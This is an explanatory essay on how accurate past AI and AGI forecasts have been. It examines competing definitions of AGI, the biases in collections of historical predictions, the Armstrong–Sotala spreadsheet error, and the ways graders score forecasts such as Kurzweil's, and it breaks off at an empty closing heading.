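# How accurate AI forecasts have been, and how far to trust near-term AGI timelines

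## What an AI timeline claims and how to make it checkable

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters give a single date, and others give probabilities for a range of dates. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, usually about a machine that can do whatever a person can do. That target is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Governments and investors now act on these forecasts, so their accuracy matters. Nobody can judge a forecast's accuracy until it is clear what would count as its coming true.

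AGI has been defined in different ways, so the term alone does not settle what a timeline predicts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to 1997. That definition covered systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels that ranked ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", comparable to unskilled humans at non-physical tasks. So in 2023, one person could have said that AGI had arrived and another that it was twenty years away, and both could have been right under different definitions.

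### Four kinds of claim

People discussing AI timelines mix up four kinds of events: a test score, a particular ability, general human-level ability, and an effect on the economy.

A forecast of a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is the easiest sort to check, but it still needs more detail than most people would think to include. ARC Prize is a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for it on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations and stores its notes. Both harnesses kept the notes Astra chose to carry forward, but the higher-scoring one also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast of "over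 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on which harness was used.

A claim about an ability concerns a job that people want done, such as coding. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking about 39 such tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. General human-level ability is a much larger claim because it covers all the tasks at once. A claim about economic effects is different again because those effects depend on firms buying the system, regulators allowing it and customers tolerating it, none of which follows from what the system can do in a laboratory.

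The same people give very different dates for different AI milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050. Asked about AI's effect on society by 2040, the experts put the largest share of their probability, 35%, on something comparable to electricity. These forecasts are compatible, but a journalist could use the same survey to write "experts expect AI to do a day's work by 2030" or "experts expect AGI in 2050", and readers would get opposite impressions.

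### Five definitions of the target

Five definitions of general ability are common. Two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), come from the survey by Grace and colleagues. Two more are questions on Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities for future events. Metaculus first published one as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and later renamed its target "weakly general AI". The text of the other, harder question also appears on the prediction market Manifold, as *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the fifth definition.

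| Target | What must exist | Physical work | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines that do every task better than human workers | Included | Below human cost | No judge named |
| FAOL | Machines that could be built to do any occupation better than human workers | Included | Below human cost | No judge named |
| "Weakly general" AI | One system that passes a modest Turing test, scores 90% on a test of common-sense reading, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | None | No limit | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers; in a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote |
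| "First general" AI | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assembles a model Ferrari from instructions, averages 90% on a broad set of exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solves 90% of interview-level coding problems with its first answer | One assembly task | No limit | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote of the author and two AI experts |
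| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | Up to five times human cost | A majority of the institute's panel |

(In a Turing test a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine.)

A forecaster with a single view of the technology can give four different dates for the four definitions. Suppose she thinks that AI will soon master anything done on a screen and that robots will lag by ten years or more. Her date for "weakly general" AI will be early, since a typical college-educated person could pass each part. Her date for the "first general" system will be later, because it requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The institute's AGI requires no robot, but it covers every desk occupation, so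 a single difficult one can delay it. HLMI comes last or nearly last, because it includes surgery and wiring houses, which machines must do more cheaply than people. Metaculus users' estimates show the same pattern. On 30 October 2025, their estimate was October 2027 on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and June 2033 for the "first general" system.

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation remains, so on a strict reading FAOL should arrive with HLMI or before it. Yet the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116. The gap persists in the latest round of the survey, at 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the reason. Some differences between dates come from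 differences between events, but this one may come largely from how people react to a question, which is a reason to be cautious about treating either date as the researchers' settled opinion.

The institute's definition is the most careful of the five about whom the machine must beat, at which tasks and at what cost. One weakness is that forecasters are predicting a vote. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects colleagues to take five years to admit it, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report introducing the panel after critics found an error in how it had framed another question of this type. The definition's wording also varies. A footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

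### What a single date leaves out

A careful forecaster thinks in terms of a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that AI will have reached a given milestone by then. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points on this curve, fitted a smooth distribution through them, and averaged the results. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the average curve gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. HLMI arriving in 2027 would therefore be surprising, but it wouldn't refute the forecast.

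The median forecast is the year in which F reaches 50%. The modal forecast is the most likely year, the one in which F rises most. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later decades and "never". Her mode is 2028. Her cumulative probabilities are 10%, 26%, 38%, 46% and 52%, so her median is 2031. A headline that she "predicts AGI in 2028" would report her mode, even though she gives a 74% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

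Real forecasts are also skewed toward later dates, because there is a limit to how early something can arrive but almost none to how late. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast for "weakly general" AI was April 2027, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before January 2026 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2030. The middle half of the forecast therefore extended fifteen months before the median and more than three years after it.

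Many published dates also carry a condition. Before the HLMI questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If a large war stopped research in 2030, the forecast would be void, not wrong. A legal ban on large training runs would be an arguable case, and it is better to have that argument before the event than after it. (Respondents to the FAOL questions received no such instruction, which may account for some of the gap between the two dates.)

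The institute's 2050 date is conditional in another way. It is the median year if the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%). The conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, or 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts, but it suggests that ignoring the condition would put the 50% date seven or eight years too early, which is a large error.

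The HLMI definition includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, a forecast can come true even if office work does not change. Neither full employment nor mass unemployment in 2047 would by itself show whether the HLMI forecast had been right. The institute's definition is a little closer to adoption because it requires the system to be on sale, though it does not require anyone to buy it.

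### Rewriting "AGI within a few years"

Suppose an executive says in October 2026 that AGI will arrive "within a few years". That forecast would be hard to prove wrong. To make it checkable, it needs a definition of AGI, a date, a probability and someone to judge the outcome. It is best to agree on these with the executive, who may otherwise reject the result.

The institute's definition is a reasonable choice for somebody who has office work in mind. It cannot be applied literally, because nobody is going to test every occupation, so the claim needs a sample. "A few years" could mean three or seven; say that the executive accepts the end of 2029. "Will" sounds like certainty, but few people will bet at 99 to 1, and after some pressing the executive settles on 70%. The claim now runs:

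> There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2029 a commercially available AI system will outperform the 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each of 30 occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The occupations will be chosen at random from an official list of mainly non-physical ones. Three judges will rule by 30 June 2030, based on published test results. The speaker will choose one judge, a critic will choose another, and those two will choose the third. If the results are missing or inconclusive, the answer is no. If war or law halts AI research for more than a year, the forecast is void.

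Each clause removes a way to dispute the outcome. The judges matter as much as the definition. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the market's creator left the outcome to agreement among "industry experts". One trader wrote that he would like to bet on a similar question but could not accept that rule, because such experts are biased. The Metaculus questions have a milder form of the same problem, since a confident and credible statement by the developers can be enough to resolve them.

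It also helps to ask for a second probability at a later date, say 2035. A person who gives 70% for 2029 and 72% for 2035 holds a strange view, perhaps that present methods will work soon or never, and nobody could tell this from the 2029 figure alone. One failure cannot refute a 70% forecast, because testing such probabilities takes a collection of forecasts and a way to score them.

### Whether AGI already exists

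In autumn 2026, people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, Information Age reports. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

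ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the most striking evidence, did not agree that AGI had been reached. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was very efficient, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the game levels. But ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

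The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for such systems, went further. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he called the model very impressive before its release but saw "no reason whatsoever" to think it AGI, since skill at mathematics implies nothing about reliability or about problems that are hard to formalise. He later objected, it seems rightly, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint about Marcus, arguing that he helped write a definition of AGI but then moved the debate to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like superintelligence. Without a fixed definition, a claim is hard to accept or reject fairly.

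Brockman's case is weak by the definitions in the table. He singled out Astra's speed with spreadsheets, forms and web pages, which is relevant to part of the institute's definition of AGI but not to surgery or the model Ferrari.

A small survey suggests that agreeing on a definition of AGI would not end the dispute. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% (23 people) said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The 22.3% is not a reliable measure of the field's opinion, because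 44% of respondents were in Europe and even a random sample of this size would have a sampling error of about eight points either way. Still, researchers given the same definition in the same nine days disagreed about whether AGI already exists, and 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

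## Collecting past forecasts without picking only the failures

How accurate past AGI forecasts appear can depend on how they are collected. Writers repeat the boldest forecasts because their failure makes a good story, but they don't have that reason to quote a research director who said in 1961 that he did not know what would happen. The forecasts made between the 1950s and about 2012 look quite different when cautious people are included.

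### The famous forecasts

The field took its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in 1956 working on machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the right scientists worked on them for a summer. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge the proposal "very wrong" because every task on the list proved much harder than the organisers had thought. That verdict is harsh, since the organisers expected progress on at least one problem, not all of them. They also gave no date for a machine with human abilities, so the proposal does not belong on a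 list of failed AGI dates.

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) published predictions that Herbert Simon had read out at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. They wrote that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". They gave no date for this, but they did date narrower achievements: "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided that the rules let it compete. According to AGIRecord, an online collection of AI predictions, no computer took the title until Deep Blue in 1997, so the forecast was about thirty years too early. Retellings can blur the dated and undated predictions. For example, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the undated sentence about the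 human mind, then remarks on the extreme changes that the speakers expected within about ten years.

Simon's best-known sentence is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage at a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's expectation about who would do which work therefore doesn't limit his claim about what machines would be able to do, which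 proved wrong by either deadline.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his deadline passed in the 1990s. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

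The most extreme forecast from the period is a disputed quotation from Minsky. In November 1970, *Life* ran an article by Brad Darrach that quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot described in the article and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon. None of this proves that Minsky didn't say something similar. He later claimed to have thought at the time that an intelligent machine might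 take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so is from 1981. A fair collection would include the quotation and mark it as disputed.

A different difficulty is deciding whether to count one person's repeated forecasts as one failure or several. In 1959, the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by" one and a half, or sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962, his guess was 1978. In 1965, he thought a machine that far surpassed any human intellect was more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his date moved sixteen years later.

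### What less famous people expected

A collection limited to dated predictions includes Simon and Minsky but leaves out Shannon and John Pierce, who were less hopeful and named no year. Shannon had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, yet by 1963 he thought the problem of machines outsmarting people lay "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, more hopeful. Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read faster than people, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

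The best evidence about ordinary researchers comes from a poll taken in 1972, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence and asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was 50 years, a longer wait than in almost any survey since. (Katja Grace also led the 2023 survey that produced the 2047 date for HLMI.)

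The poll's respondents apparently had only five options, so somebody who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. *Michie Survey*, by the AI timelines research group AI Impacts, notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The poll also came sixteen years after Dartmouth, when respondents had already watched the early hopes fade, so it cannot show what the average researcher believed in 1957. It does show that by 1972, less than two years after *Life* had told its readers to expect human-level machines soon, most people in and around the field did not.

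A long forecast can also serve the forecaster's interests. Also in 1972, ten researchers, among them Michie and McCarthy, met at Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence and claimed it was too early to speculate about them. Powell (2023) argues that this was disingenuous, because the same people were predicting risks from their work while putting off any action to an uncertain future.

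### A database of 95 predictions

Most later work relies on a collection from the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's.

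Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's date for a group of experts. For predictions of a machine slightly below human level, or well above it, he used the stated date without adjustment. He had to judge whether a phrase like "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline.

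AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person had implied that AI was more likely than not. On its edited version of the data, this gave a median of 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's coding.

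The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered around the same range. Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it, so they rejected the theory.

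The bunching doesn't prove that people always predict AI is twenty years away, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, as AI Impacts notes. People who write in the same period, with the same evidence, will tend to name similar dates. Showing a habit would require many forecasts from well-separated decades, and the database has few early ones. Six very early predictions in AI Impacts' version did place AI unusually close, all nearer than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of that happening. Apart from those six, predictions from before and after 2000 looked much alike.

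Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts showed no sign of being better than non-experts at estimating AI timelines. Of the predictions they labelled "expert", 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 (39%) of the "non-expert" ones, and graphs of the two groups looked almost identical.

### The spreadsheet error

This conclusion rested on a misread column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that somebody else had relied on experts. That entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Kaj Sotala suggested that the entry must have been mistaken for a record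 of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was an error.

So an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted an expert could count as an expert. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Darrach, the author of the disputed *Life* article, was classified as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by each forecaster's occupation. "AGI researchers" here means people working specifically on general intelligence rather than on other areas of AI.

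| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different. AI Impacts found that, among predictions made since 2000, the median AI researcher predicted a date 18 years later than the median AGI researcher did. However, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and AI Impacts counts only nine people in the "everyone else" group.

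Much of the original analysis still holds because it never used the faulty column, including the findings of wide disagreement between forecasters and bunching across the whole set. AI Impacts also confirmed, on the edited data, that a forecaster's age had almost no relation to how far away they put AI (a correlation of −0.017). The claim that experts are indistinguishable from everyone else no longer holds. The corrected data show that different groups hold different opinions, but without an AGI to check those opinions against, nobody can tell from these data whether experts are more accurate than other groups.

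Readers still meet the old claim, partly because Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014, two years before Grace published her correction.

### How common was over-optimism?

Muehlhauser tested the view that people should discount today's AI forecasts because the field has gone through repeated rounds of hype about human-level machines. He read histories of the field and checked many predictions in context. He judged that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973 and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

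Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s, the usual example of a second wave of optimism about AGI, was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the MIRI database held only three individual predictions of human-level AI, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three came from extrapolating computer power, not from excitement about expert systems. Senior researchers also warned against inflated expectations in 1984, near the height of the boom. Muehlhauser calls his evidence mixed and his search unsystematic, but if he is right, there was only one clear wave of optimism about AGI before the 1990s, which is too little evidence for a rule about how such waves end.

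His study also shows how narrow the database is. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, 65 predictions remained. He sorted them into 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those figures add up to 75, so the 29 is probably a slip for 19, which would fit both the total and his statement that the three named groups make up about 70%. Either way, much of what looks like sixty years of opinion comes from two small circles. The people who searched for the predictions moved in those circles too, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts would have found different forecasts.

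Even a wider search would tend to find early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. People who collect forecasts can add to this bias. When Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the original database listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

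AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimates that such effects make the median date less than a decade earlier. AI researchers interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median date of 2062, while the median from AI researchers' public statements was 2051. For AGI researchers, however, the interviews gave a slightly earlier date than the public statements.

Even carefully sampled surveys of experts may be biased toward early dates, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this bias makes forecasts about two decades earlier in the groups selected most strongly for optimism. That is a rough guess, since a group's optimism could also come from knowing more.

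### Why the record can only show forecasts that came too early

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. Forecasts whose dates have not come cannot be scored yet, a problem statisticians call censoring.

Suppose 100 people each name a year for AGI, and their dates fall evenly over the next 50 years, two per year. If AGI has not arrived by the end of year 20, forty forecasts have expired and the other sixty cannot be graded yet. Someone checking the record could truthfully report that every forecast tested so far was too early, and most readers would take this to mean that the forecasters were far too optimistic.

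If AGI arrives in year 22, the final count is 42 forecasts too early, 2 correct and 56 too late, so most forecasters were too pessimistic. If it arrives in year 40 instead, the count is 78 too early, 2 correct and 20 too late. The report in year 20 would have been the same in both cases.

The absence of AGI is still evidence. Suppose optimists gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by year 20, sceptics gave it 20%, and it didn't arrive. The sceptics gave this outcome an 80% chance and the optimists gave it 20%, so the odds should shift by a factor of four towards the sceptics. The factor is the same whether there are five optimists or five hundred, because they were all forecasting the same event. A list of forty such failed forecasts therefore contains only one fact, that AGI had not arrived by year 20.

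Michie's poll shows the same thing happening with real answers. When Grace wrote about it in January 2015, only the answers of 20 years or less had expired, so 27% of all the answers had proved too early. That share rose to 59% when the 50-year answers expired in 2022, though the answers themselves had not changed. These percentages also don't measure how early the answers were. The 50-year answers were only about four years too early if the people who claimed in autumn 2026 that AGI had arrived were right, but 50 years too early if it arrives in 2072.

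### Rules for a fair sample

Researchers should choose the source and period before reading any forecasts. They might take every article in one journal from 1956 to 1973, or every speaker at a particular conference. A search for notable predictions will mostly find those that other writers have already picked out for being wrong.

Unremarkable forecasts need to count as much as dramatic ones. The MIRI database originally listed Michie's poll as a single prediction, apparently with an accidental duplicate, although the poll had 63 answers and the database held only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Each answer deserves its own entry, and "not before 2050" should count as much as "by 2050". Authors who gave no date should also be counted, in a category of their own, because most early publications in the field did not say how fast progress would be. Repeated forecasts by one person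 need a limit. AI Impacts removed any that the same person had made less than ten years apart, which would leave Good with at most two entries.

The result should include ungraded forecasts as well as failures. For Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 database, that means reporting that 15 of the 95 predictions had failed because their dates had passed, and that 80 were still open. The median date was 2030, so at least half of them are still open in October 2026.

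## Deciding whether a forecast came true

Two people can grade the same list of forecasts honestly and report very different success rates, either because they disagree about the facts or because they grade by different rules. Somebody has to decide who grades, whether a near miss earns partial credit, how to read a vague word such as "common", and how to score an event that happened after the deadline.

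### One record under three rules

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its rules, so readers can see how much these choices matter. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its authors mark each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a short reason. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, and 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

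A partial is a forecast that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size. Half credit is only a convention. A reader who cares mostly about direction could give full credit, which would raise the rate to 67%. The rule matters even more when comparing one year with another:

| Forecasts made in | Partials earn nothing | Partials earn half | Partials earn full credit |
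|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (5 hits, 2 partials, 3 misses) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 (2 hits, 5 partials, 3 misses) | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The share of forecasts judged to have come true fell from 50% to 20% in a year under the strict rule and did not change under the most generous one. With ten forecasts a year, even that fall could easily be due to chance.

The State of AI Report counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. It also marked as a miss its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model, although this later came true. This is the right rule for a one-year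 forecast, since anybody who acted on the forecast would have acted too soon. But it loses information, because a forecast that came true three years late gets the same mark as one that never came true. A grader can avoid this by recording the delay next to the verdict. Counting both examples as hits would raise the strict rate only to 51%.

The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they warn readers to be suspicious of those graded as partial hits. Some of the hits are judgement calls too. The forecasters had predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist". A paper written by a system from the company Sakana AI scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop, and the company then withdrew it, as it had agreed to do beforehand. The forecasters counted this as a hit, but a stricter grader could object that a withdrawn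 paper doesn't count as accepted.

The *State of AI Report* also argues that its 48% hit rate is better than it looks, because most of its predictions concern unlikely events. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) provides a small outside check. The median estimate from 31 forecasters was about four of the eight predictions, and the report later graded five as true. The forecasters therefore gave the average prediction about even odds of being judged true, which doesn't suggest that most of the events were unlikely. However, they may have expected generous grading, and this was only one year's list.

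### Kurzweil's predictions, graded by himself and by others

Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later reviewed his 147 predictions for that year in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counting 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His usual claim of 86% accuracy combines the first two groups. "Essentially correct" meant a year or two off, according to an article quoted by Dan Luu, who has graded several futurists. Counting those 12 predictions as correct raised Kurzweil's accuracy from 78% to 86%.

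Stuart Armstrong, who also analysed the MIRI database, asked volunteers to grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided them into 172 statements, which nine people marked on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the site Youtopia, graded the statements separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

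| Grader | Target year | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

(The remaining assessments by volunteers were "cannot decide".)

Kurzweil's high opinion of his own record is not unusual. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reviews his own forecasts from the 1990s and rates 66% as correct and 22% as essentially correct, for a total of 88%. Luu, by contrast, gave Kurzweil 7%. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* objects that Luu judges forecasting records very differently from how its author would.

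Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons for the gap. One is that a text can be divided into predictions in different ways. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The success rate is 50% if these count as two predictions, but 0% if they count as one on the grounds that the second part adds little more than that the world would stay as it was. Dividing a text into more predictions can also make a forecaster look worse. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, the forecaster has made one mistake or four, depending on how they are counted.

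Vague verbs cause similar trouble. "People use X" could mean that most people do or that a few do, and Kurzweil had an incentive to choose the reading that was easier to satisfy. The volunteers may have been biased the other way, since a grader who hasn't heard of a product will mark it as nonexistent. They were readers of an online forum who did not claim to be experts on every technology in the book. Even so, the two groups' results for 2009 are much closer to each other than to Kurzweil's, and Armstrong's conclusion that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment" seems fair.

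For the 2019 round, the grading instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* settled some of these questions in advance. Graders were to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A prediction of a pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Graders also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 and became much closer to true a few months later for reasons that had little to do with his argument.

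Ignoring how trivial a forecast is makes grading easier, but it also means the score doesn't measure skill. The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. The five statements they unanimously called false were about things like convincing virtual touch and three-dimensional phone calls.

Some readers thought that Kurzweil had the right events but the wrong dates. If he is always ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he thinks, they should come true by 2039, since he made them twenty years ahead. Checking the predictions again in those years would be a weak test of either theory, because many of them will stay true once they become true, so his score should rise with time whichever theory is right.

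### A sceptic's scorecard

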